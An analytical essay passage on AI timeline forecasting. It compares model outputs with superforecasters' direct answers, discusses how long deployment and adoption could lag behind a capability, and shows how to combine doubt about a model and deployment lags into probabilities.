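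In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had found that her starting price for computation was too high. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity, not the third she had assumed. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from late 2023, her median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away.

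### The superforecasters' inputs

The tournament's questions covered price, spending and algorithms, though none matched Cotra's inputs exactly. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the estimates:

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
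| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Growth in spending makes the most difference. If a training run costs $35 million in 2024 and spending doubles every 8.4 years, a run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. Cotra's conservative forecast was $300 million for 2025. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than she did, but their question was about a standard image-recognition test, and progress on a narrow test is usually easier than progress on general ability. Slowing their rate of progress by a factor of 1.7 to allow for this hardly changed the model's output.

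With the superforecasters' median inputs and Cotra's estimate of the computation required, the model gave a probability of about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and its median moved to about 2090. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* also lists 2090 as the median under Cotra's own most conservative settings.

The direct answers came from a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median superforecaster gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100. Uncertainty about the inputs cannot explain why the answers were so low, because the model's estimate for the same date was still 31% with the superforecasters' most conservative inputs.

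Each input came from 31 or 32 superforecasters, while 78 answered the survey, and the two groups only partly overlap. Hadshar reran the model using only inputs from people who had also completed the survey, and the result did not change. But at least 47 of the 78 direct answers came from people who had not estimated every input. So the comparison shows that the group's median answers are inconsistent with each other, but individual superforecasters may have been more or less consistent than the medians suggest.

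### The same test with another model

The research group Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. As *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* explains, it estimates the computation required by extrapolating scaling laws, the regular way in which AI models improve with more computation and data, instead of by analogy with biology. Hadshar replaced its default inputs for spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's:

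| Source of those inputs | Median date | By 2050 | By 2070 | Direct answer for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | – |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 16% |

Epoch AI's defaults continue past trends and are not its staff's all-things-considered forecasts. In the defaults, spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 11% in the superforecasters' estimates.

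The gap between the model's forecast and the direct answer is even wider here than in Cotra's model, and there is a gap for the experts too. The superforecasters' estimates imply a 35% probability by 2070 in one model and 53% in the other. The forecast implied by a person's estimates therefore depends heavily on the inputs that person did not supply.

### Did they reject the model?

The most important of those missing inputs is the computation required. Cotra told Filan that her distribution for it spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and the tournament had no question about it. Hadshar doubts, based on the participants' comments, that they would have accepted the model's assumptions. Some teams argued that scaling might stop working and that AI would need new breakthroughs.

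If this were the whole explanation, the superforecasters would have to disbelieve the models very strongly. Suppose a superforecaster puts the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at 35% if Cotra's model is sound and at zero if it isn't. An overall probability of 3.75% then implies only an 11% chance that the model is sound. The same calculation for the Direct Approach gives 7%. Both figures would be even lower if the superforecaster allowed some chance of transformative AI by another route.

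A review posted with Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that such doubts belong inside the model. Someone who thinks data is the real constraint can raise the requirement and make it fall only as fast as data collection improves. On this view, the superforecasters could have kept the framework and reproduced their 3.75% with a high enough requirement. This works for doubts about whether computation will produce capable AI, but it is an awkward way to express doubts about capable AI's effect on the economy, since the calculation stops before AI has any economic effect.

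### Capability and growth

The survey asked about growth that has already happened, while Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford a training run. Other users of the model have made the same distinction. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* uses different inputs and gets a median of 2036, but warns that this is not a forecast of widespread deployment.

Cotra defined transformative AI as making growth ten times as fast as today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years. That is about 32% a year, roughly twice the survey's threshold of 15%. So the superforecasters gave a low probability to a weaker economic effect than Cotra's, and their doubts must concern the steps between affordable computation and 15% growth.

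Another survey question defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that brings about a comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. The drop from the model's 35% to 13% is a factor of 2.7, and the drop from 13% to 3.75% is a factor of 3.5, so doubts about economic growth account for at least as much of the gap as doubts about AGI.

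If 15% growth would require AGI, the superforecasters' medians imply roughly a 29% chance of such growth by 2070, given that AGI arrives by then. The experts gave 25% for AGI and 16% for transformative AI, which implies 64%. These figures are rough because the ratio of two medians may not match what any individual believed.

The superforecasters' probability of 15% growth was 3% for 2100, lower than their answer for 2070. If their low figure reflected an expected long delay in deployment, the probability should have risen noticeably between 2070 and 2100 as the economy caught up with the technology. Taken literally, their answers suggest that they doubted such growth would come at all, but the two answers contradict each other, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed about timing.

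### Answers that contradict each other

If growth reaches 15% in some year by 2070, it has also done so by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower than the probability for 2070. Unless different people answered the two questions, some respondents must have given 2100 the lower probability, because otherwise the median for 2100 would be at least as high as the median for 2070.

The experts' answers were worse, falling from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100. Among the AI specialists, the figures were 15% and 5%. The questions' wording may partly explain the drop, because the 2070 question named transformative AI, while the 2100 question mentioned only world output.

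About 38% of superforecasters in the same survey agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. The 50-year window ends only two years after 2070, which can hardly explain the difference, but some people may agree with a statement they consider less than 50% likely.

The superforecasters' error of 0.75 percentage points is far too small to explain the gap between 35% and 3.75%. A larger and more important inconsistency involves a tournament question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about 20% and 60%, so on this question they roughly agreed with the model for 2050 and gave a higher probability for 2100.

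Their 13% probability of AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with those answers. The definitions differ, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question. Unlike the tournament, the survey also didn't reward accuracy or include team discussion. Their forecast for economic growth was much more stable, at 2.75% by 2100 in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The best-supported reading is that the superforecasters disagreed with the model mainly about growth, and that their view on when AGI would arrive depended on how they were asked.

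### What later data showed about the inputs

The cost of the largest training run passed the $35 million forecast more than a year early. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run as of 2023 cost $60 million. Teams with low forecasts had argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting costs and that a shortage of text would keep models small. By 2023 the price of computation was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and Cotra's price forecast was wrong too, though closer.

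Cotra's most consequential error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, estimates that algorithmic efficiency actually improved by 200% a year, while she had assumed 30%. The superforecasters' halving time corresponds to about 54% a year, which is closer but still much too slow. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she estimated that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, moves its date for AGI to about 2030.

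That only partly vindicates the approach. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's view, her weighted average landed near a plausible value, though possibly by luck. The retrospective also quotes researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving times. Cotra's personal median was almost the same as the model's, so its errors carried over into her own forecast.

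The superforecasters' direct answers did not come from the model, so their mistake about spending did not affect those answers through it. Correcting the mistake would raise the model output based on their estimates and widen the gap between that output and their direct answers. A forecaster who had rejected the model for other reasons could accept the correction and still give 3.75%.

The mistake is still evidence about their judgement, because people who thought training costs had levelled off had a poor understanding of where AI was heading and presumably based their AGI forecasts on it. But it is only one mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

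It is weaker evidence against their forecast for growth, because growth depends on how an economy responds to capable AI as well as on how soon it arrives. The AI Futures Project considers it about as likely as not that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If that happens, the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 will look far too low, but whether their 3.75% for growth also looks too low will depend on how quickly people put such systems to work and how much that raises output.

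## Why do forecasters add time for deployment, and how large is the delay?

An AI that could do most office work would take time to raise a country's output after its training finished. Its developer would test it and probably use it internally before giving customers access. Most firms would then need longer still to find work for it and reorganise around it. Forecasters who expect this to take years often add a deployment delay to the date their model gives. This is justified only if the model predicts the date of an earlier event than the one they want to forecast.

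### Five dates

The arrival of an AI capability can mean any of five dates:

| Date | What has happened by then | A forecast that asks about it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory date | A trained system has the capability | TED-AI |
| Internal-use date | The developer's own staff rely on the system | Automated Coder |
| Release date | Customers can get access to it | When a named model goes on sale |
| Adoption date | People use it for a stated share of their work | AI's share of work tasks |
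| Economic date | Its effect is visible in output or employment | Transformative AI, defined as 15% growth |

In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" as a common error. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2040 may not disagree, if one means the date it exists in a laboratory and the other means the date it affects the economy.

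A forecaster who uses Cotra's date for an affordable training run to estimate a date for 15% growth has to allow for training, release and adoption, and for the chance that growth never follows. But a Superhuman AI Researcher works inside the company that built it, so slow software adoption by hospitals and banks is no reason to add five years to its date.

Forecasters can also easily count a delay twice. The AI Futures Project's preferred method extrapolates the coding uplift that programmers get in practice. If programmers distrust the AI or spend hours checking its work, measured uplift is already lower, so a separate allowance for their slow adoption would count that delay again. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead made a similar point in August 2026: he thought the uplift trend should already reflect AI's weak judgement, unless judgement becomes a tighter limit later. Revenue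 trends also already reflect slow adoption, since companies earned that revenue from customers they had already persuaded to buy.

### Reasons to expect a long delay

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has long argued that forecasters underrate regulation, published one of the larger adjustments. In December 2022, he reported in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) that his model gave a median of 2037 for transformative AI and that his own median was ten years later, in 2047. He was forecasting the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He noted that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before then.

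Barnett attributed his late date to possible coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about the subject. If none of these applied, he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039. These possibilities therefore account for at least eight of the ten years between his model's median and his own, though he did not say how many years came from regulation alone. He had previously expected regulation to cause a 20-year delay, but now thought three to ten years more reasonable. His estimate is a weak basis for a precise adjustment because he gave no data for either figure and lowered it by at least ten years on reflection.

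Which dates regulation delays matters more than how many years it adds. One commenter on Barnett's post expected regulation to slow the broad use of AI and the replacement of jobs far more than the development of dangerous systems. Such rules would postpone the adoption and economic dates but barely change the laboratory date. Barnett replied that governments could also tax or limit chips, which would postpone all five dates. He thought there was more than a 10% chance of controls that would cut the computing power available to the largest developers by over 99%. Another commenter thought that a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months.

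Both claims about chips can be right. A 100% tax halves what a fixed budget buys, which sets developers back by one doubling of computing power, while a 99% cut sets them back by about 6.6 doublings. If effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) doubles once a year, the delays are one year and nearly seven. But it has grown much faster, and at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten estimated in its retrospective on Cotra's model, the delays are about three and a half months and two years. This assumes that growth continues at its old rate from the lower level, although a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow it.

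In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for delay. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, early adoption by users, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. In a September 2025 guide to the paper, they add that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better system does not remove them.

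Poor reliability is one reason products lag behind methods. A firm gains little from an agent that does a job correctly nine times out of ten if someone has to check all ten results to find the mistake. Narayanan, Kapoor and others propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). A benchmark that records only average accuracy can therefore make a system look closer to deployment than it is.

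Even a reliable system may not save much until people reorganise their work around it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little on its own, and the large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories to suit many small motors. The guide adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up, because earlier software had already achieved most of the possible gains there. The remaining bottleneck may be a legal requirement or an institution that is slow to change. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

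Physical production also limits how fast AI can be deployed. Robots and chips have to be manufactured, and a chip factory takes about three years to build. Barnett estimated in 2023 that all the AI chips then in the world could run about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the brain, compared with a human workforce of over three billion. More chips and more efficient software have since raised that number, but the estimate shows why AI's economic effects can come later than the capability in the laboratory, even without regulation.

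Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures that seem to show AI spreading fast. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

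One of their examples also supports a shorter delay. Almost a year after OpenAI had added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically, so the increase didn't depend on people taking years to change their habits.

### Reasons to expect a short one

AI developers can use their own systems internally without having to sell them or get a customer's approval, and they decide for themselves whether to adopt what they built. If AI research is the first work to be automated, AI could advance a long way before most firms have adopted it. The delay before release hardly matters for forecasts of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher.

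The main argument for expecting faster wide adoption is that capable AI can help install itself. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that firms adopted computers slowly because they had to hire technicians, security experts and specialist programmers. An AI able to do those jobs could start connecting itself to a firm's systems the day after the contract was signed, and could also plan the staff's training.

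Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He declines to give a 75th percentile because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

He starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every respect, so he takes ten years as a naive median. Regulation accounts for much of the probability he puts above three years and nearly all of what he puts above ten. He expects regulators to come to accept AI after it first succeeds in jobs that need no approval, and notes that regulation has delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five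 years. One technology and one company are weak evidence for a median, but his wide range reflects that.

He also gives even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after the first AI able to do 90% of knowledge work. If so, the product will have changed completely before the original version has finished spreading. Past adoption curves may then be a poor guide, because computers did not improve that quickly. A firm that put off buying a computer in 1985 could not buy one three years later that was able to reorganise the firm.

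The two sides disagree mainly about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly cannot. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near that. That view is harder to accept now that METR estimates Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But the estimate covers research inside one company, where the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest.

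A third possibility is that slow adoption also delays the laboratory date. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that the faster AI spreads, the more economic and social friction it causes, and that this friction lengthens development cycles and weakens the commercial and political case for further progress. A forecaster who accepts this cannot just add a delay to a model's output, because deployment affects the model's inputs.

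### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Regulation can also postpone the laboratory date, so readers need to know whether a forecast already allows for it. Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts could not tell. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but that they had not thought much about it and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

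The decision separates a technical question from a political one, so people who disagree about politics can still use the answer. But anyone who wants to know what will happen must also estimate the probability of a slowdown large enough to matter, and what the forecast would be if it happened. The unconditional probability is the average of the forecasts with and without a slowdown, weighted by how likely each case is.

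If a reader uses Halstead's 60% as the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 without a serious slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would lower it to 20%, the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. With the same 25% chance of a mild slowdown that lowers the figure only to 50%, the result is 57.5%, so the severity of a slowdown can matter as much as its probability.

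The probability of a slowdown also depends on the date. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, governments will have had little time to prevent it, so the possibility of a slowdown lowers the early part of the curve less than the later part. Forecasters also need to allow for wars and recessions, because the phrase "technically feasible" seems to exclude them. A ban on AI in medical diagnosis, for example, belongs in a forecast of adoption, not in the probability of a slowdown.

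When the group adopted the condition of no slowdown, it was fairly close to assuming business as usual, but it has since become a stronger assumption. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, though the head of Nvidia had already objected.

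They have agreed to much less than a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as still thinking that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Lifland favours pausing as soon as possible and thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of a well-designed pause at only 15%, even if the United States wanted one and opened negotiations with China. These views suggest that a modest slowdown is more likely than a long one, so a slowdown would not necessarily mean a delay of many years.

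### How long have recent delays been?

Events in 2026 give some evidence about the delays before internal use and before release, but they all come from two companies, and none involves an AI that could replace most workers.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve later models. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait falls between the laboratory date and internal use, but it can also postpone later laboratory dates because AI now contributes to AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

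Each delay is two to three times as long as the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model. The delay is shorter than all the waits combined because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days if research stopped completely during each one. He finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and the simulation suggests that the total delay would be shorter than 84 days.

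Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because the postponement is a one-off and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Strictly speaking, the postponement already breaks the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but its effect is too small to change any of the group's published dates.

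The delay between a restricted release and a general one has been longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public therefore waited between six and ten weeks, and even then did not get everything the selected organisations had. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic had the model in its laboratory before April.

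Governments can also intervene after a release. According to Parekh, in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The twenty-day removal was far shorter than the three to ten years Barnett had in mind, but it shows that a government can act within weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a forecaster should predict when a capability will arrive rather than when a particular product will be released. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A forecast of its release date might never resolve. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a model of at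 least that generation.

These cases support adding weeks or a few months to get from a laboratory date to a release date. They don't support adding years unless the forecaster expects much stricter regulation than any so far, or a system that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. Estimates of the delay from release to wide adoption do run to years.

### How have forecasts of adoption turned out?

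Some shorter-range forecasts of adoption have resolved or nearly resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares them with what happened. Several come from LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
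| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Effect on output and employment by 2026 | no large effect (most forecasters) | no large effect |

The revenue figures are annualised, which means they are a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Forecasters underestimated every rise they expected, with the possible exception of Todd's own revenue forecast. His median was $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He now thinks this could prove too high, although the outcome should fall within his stated range.

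When revenue is growing this fast, a forecast can miss by a large percentage and still be only a few months off. Anthropic's $65 billion was 71% above the figure in *AI 2027*, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that such revenue is currently growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, and at that rate a 71% rise takes only three to four months. The superforecasters were off by at least five months, since revenue had passed their December figure by July.

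Forecasts of capabilities have often missed by more than forecasts of adoption. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April, eight months early. Todd expected a score of 97% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2030, and AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave ranges for two measures of adoption and three of capabilities. Both adoption measures, the share of work and revenue, fell within his ranges or look likely to, but two of the three capability measures were far above theirs.

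Adoption forecasts have missed by less than capability forecasts, but the comparison favours them. If Todd's panel forecast the share of work after he joined in August 2025, the forecasters were looking at most about four months ahead, and an error of more than 40% is not small over that period. Many of the capability forecasts were made more than a year ahead. Benchmark scores also tend to jump from low to nearly full marks, which makes errors in forecasting them look dramatic.

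Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. A few firms that run AI agents all day can pay more than millions of occasional users, so revenue can grow quickly while most workplaces hardly change. Overall progress has gone at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, with capabilities behind the scenario and revenue ahead of it. Delaying everything in the scenario equally would have made its revenue forecast worse.

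The correct forecasts of no large economic effect are weak evidence of skill, because predicting no change is right in most years, as it is for Sempere's rare catastrophes. The adoption figures also implied no large effect. Narayanan's slides convert 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which means an hour of AI use saves about a quarter of an hour. If the same ratio held for the 5.7% of tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, the gain would be about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

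The missing effect could therefore mean that the economy is slow to respond to AI, or equally that people were still using AI for too few tasks, and saving too little time on each, for an effect to show. To separate the two explanations, forecasters would need to see output stay flat after AI had taken over a large share of work.

Forecasts of social effects have done worse over longer periods. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong. Kokotajlo has conceded the point. Guessing next year's revenue from this year's is much easier than guessing how people will react to a new technology.

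Every resolved forecast of adoption so far concerns AI that people use as a tool. Alexander's diffusion gap begins only when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by itself, and he argues the gap would be short because such an AI would manage its own introduction. Firms' use of today's assistants gives little evidence about whether it would, so adding either three or ten years to a forecast of wide adoption is still defensible.

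## How is a departure from a model written as a probability?

A forecaster who distrusts a model can write down a different number. Splitting the change into parts takes more work, but lets other people see how much the forecaster doubts the model and what the forecaster expects to happen if the model is wrong.

An invented example can illustrate the main methods. A model gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2035. The cumulative probability is zero at the end of 2026 and rises linearly from each date to the next.

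### Doubt about the model

The model's 50% is the chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 if the model is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. No argument can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken, so the reader has to account for it.

Either the model is sound or it isn't, so the law of total probability gives

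P(milestone) = P(milestone | sound) × P(sound) + P(milestone | unsound) × P(unsound).

Write *w* for the model weight, which is the probability that the model is sound, *M* for the model output and *A* for the alternative forecast, the one that applies if the model is unsound. The formula becomes

*P* = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*A*.

Suppose a forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.7 and would otherwise assign probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% to the three dates. The combined probability for 2030 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. The other two dates come to 24% and 68%, and the median moves from the end of 2030 to the second half of 2032.

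Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The reader's probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be trivial for moderate probabilities, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That is true when flaws are very unlikely, but a timelines model is much less secure, and a 30% chance that it is unsound lowers the 80% for 2035 by 12 points.

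A model is "sound" here if it is what Ord and colleagues call adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires, even if some of its details are wrong. The same model can therefore deserve different weights on different questions. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo says he trusts his group's model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

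To estimate the weight, Ord and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. For AI, the theory might be that more computation and better algorithms will keep making AI more capable, and the model would be one particular set of equations. Probabilities of 90%, 80% and 97% would give a weight of about 0.7. Calculation errors are common enough that the estimate should allow for them. The paper cites a check of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets. Many such errors would have little effect on a forecast, but the bug in the AI Futures Project's first model did change its forecast.

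### Choosing the alternative forecast

Rearranging the formula gives the size and direction of the adjustment:

*P* − *M* = (1 − *w*)(*A* − *M*).

The weight determines how far the forecast moves towards the alternative, but the direction depends only on whether the alternative is above or below the model. If the forecaster in the example had expected 40%, 60% and 90% if the model is unsound, the same 30% doubt would have raised the forecast to 33%, 53% and 83%. So doubting the model is not a reason to forecast a later date unless the forecaster also expects a later date if the model is unsound.

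Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. They agree in general, but point out that almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher, and almost any alternative to an estimate near 100% is lower. On a timelines curve, most alternatives are higher at dates where the model gives 2% and lower at dates where it gives 98%. A forecaster who doesn't know which way the model errs should therefore usually widen the curve at both ends, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025. To repeatedly shift the curve later, Lifland also had to believe that the errors he couldn't identify made the model's dates too early.

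The formula also works backwards. Halstead's cut from 70% to 60% for January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035, is what a forecaster would get by putting 20% weight on an alternative of 20% and 40%:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

He did not describe his reasoning this way, and other combinations of weight and alternative fit equally well. With half the weight on the model, the alternative would be 50% and 70%. But the chance that the model is unsound cannot be much smaller. Even if the milestone had no chance of arriving by 2030 in that case, the chance would have to be one in seven to lower the forecast from 70% to 60%.

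The alternative can come from a second model, though that model may share the first one's weaknesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses eight parameters where the AI Futures Project's model uses 33. The main one is *f*, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, which makes their labour 1 / (1 − *f*) times as effective, so automating half the tasks doubles it. The extra research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms raise *f* along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. In February 2026, the model's median date for 99% automation was 2032, based on assumptions that Kwa intended to be conservative.

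Kwa built the model partly because a single parameter of the larger one, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move its Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. His model does not use time horizons, so it is a good alternative for someone who doubts that parameter. But it keeps the same basic theory, and its inputs are educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models, so it is a poor alternative for someone who doubts that research progress will continue. That person needs an alternative that covers the possibility of progress hitting a wall. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless that happens or somebody deliberately slows progress.

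### Adding a delay

Doubt changes the probability of the event the model describes. A deployment delay changes the event, for example from the first system with a capability to that system's wide use. The delay is uncertain too, so the forecaster needs a distribution of lags. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the capability exists by date *t*, and *p*ₖ is the probability that deployment then takes *k* years, the probability of deployment by *t* is

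*D*(*t*) = Σ *p*ₖ *F*(*t* − *k*).

Take lags of one, three and seven years with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. For wide use by the end of 2035, the capability has to exist by the end of 2034, 2032 or 2028 respectively. The model's curve gives 74%, 62% and 30% for those dates, so the answer is

0.5 × 74% + 0.3 × 62% + 0.2 × 30% = 61.6%.

The model's 80% for the capability becomes about 62% for its wide use. Applying the same lags to the forecast that already allows for doubt gives about 52%:

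| Forecast | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| With doubt | 24% | 41% | 68% |
| With lags | 7.5% | 24.5% | 61.6% |
| With doubt and lags | 6.0% | 19.9% | 51.6% |

Moving the whole curve by the average lag, which here is 2.8 years, makes the probability for 2030 too low. It gives 18% when the right answer is 24.5%, because half the time deployment takes only a year, and those cases supply most of the early probability. The same shift works well enough for 2035, where it gives 63%.

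The formula assumes that the lags don't depend on when the capability arrives. If firms and regulators would be better prepared in 2034 than in 2028, later arrivals should have shorter lags. A Monte Carlo simulation can easily include this by drawing the arrival date first in each run, then drawing a lag from a distribution that depends on that date.

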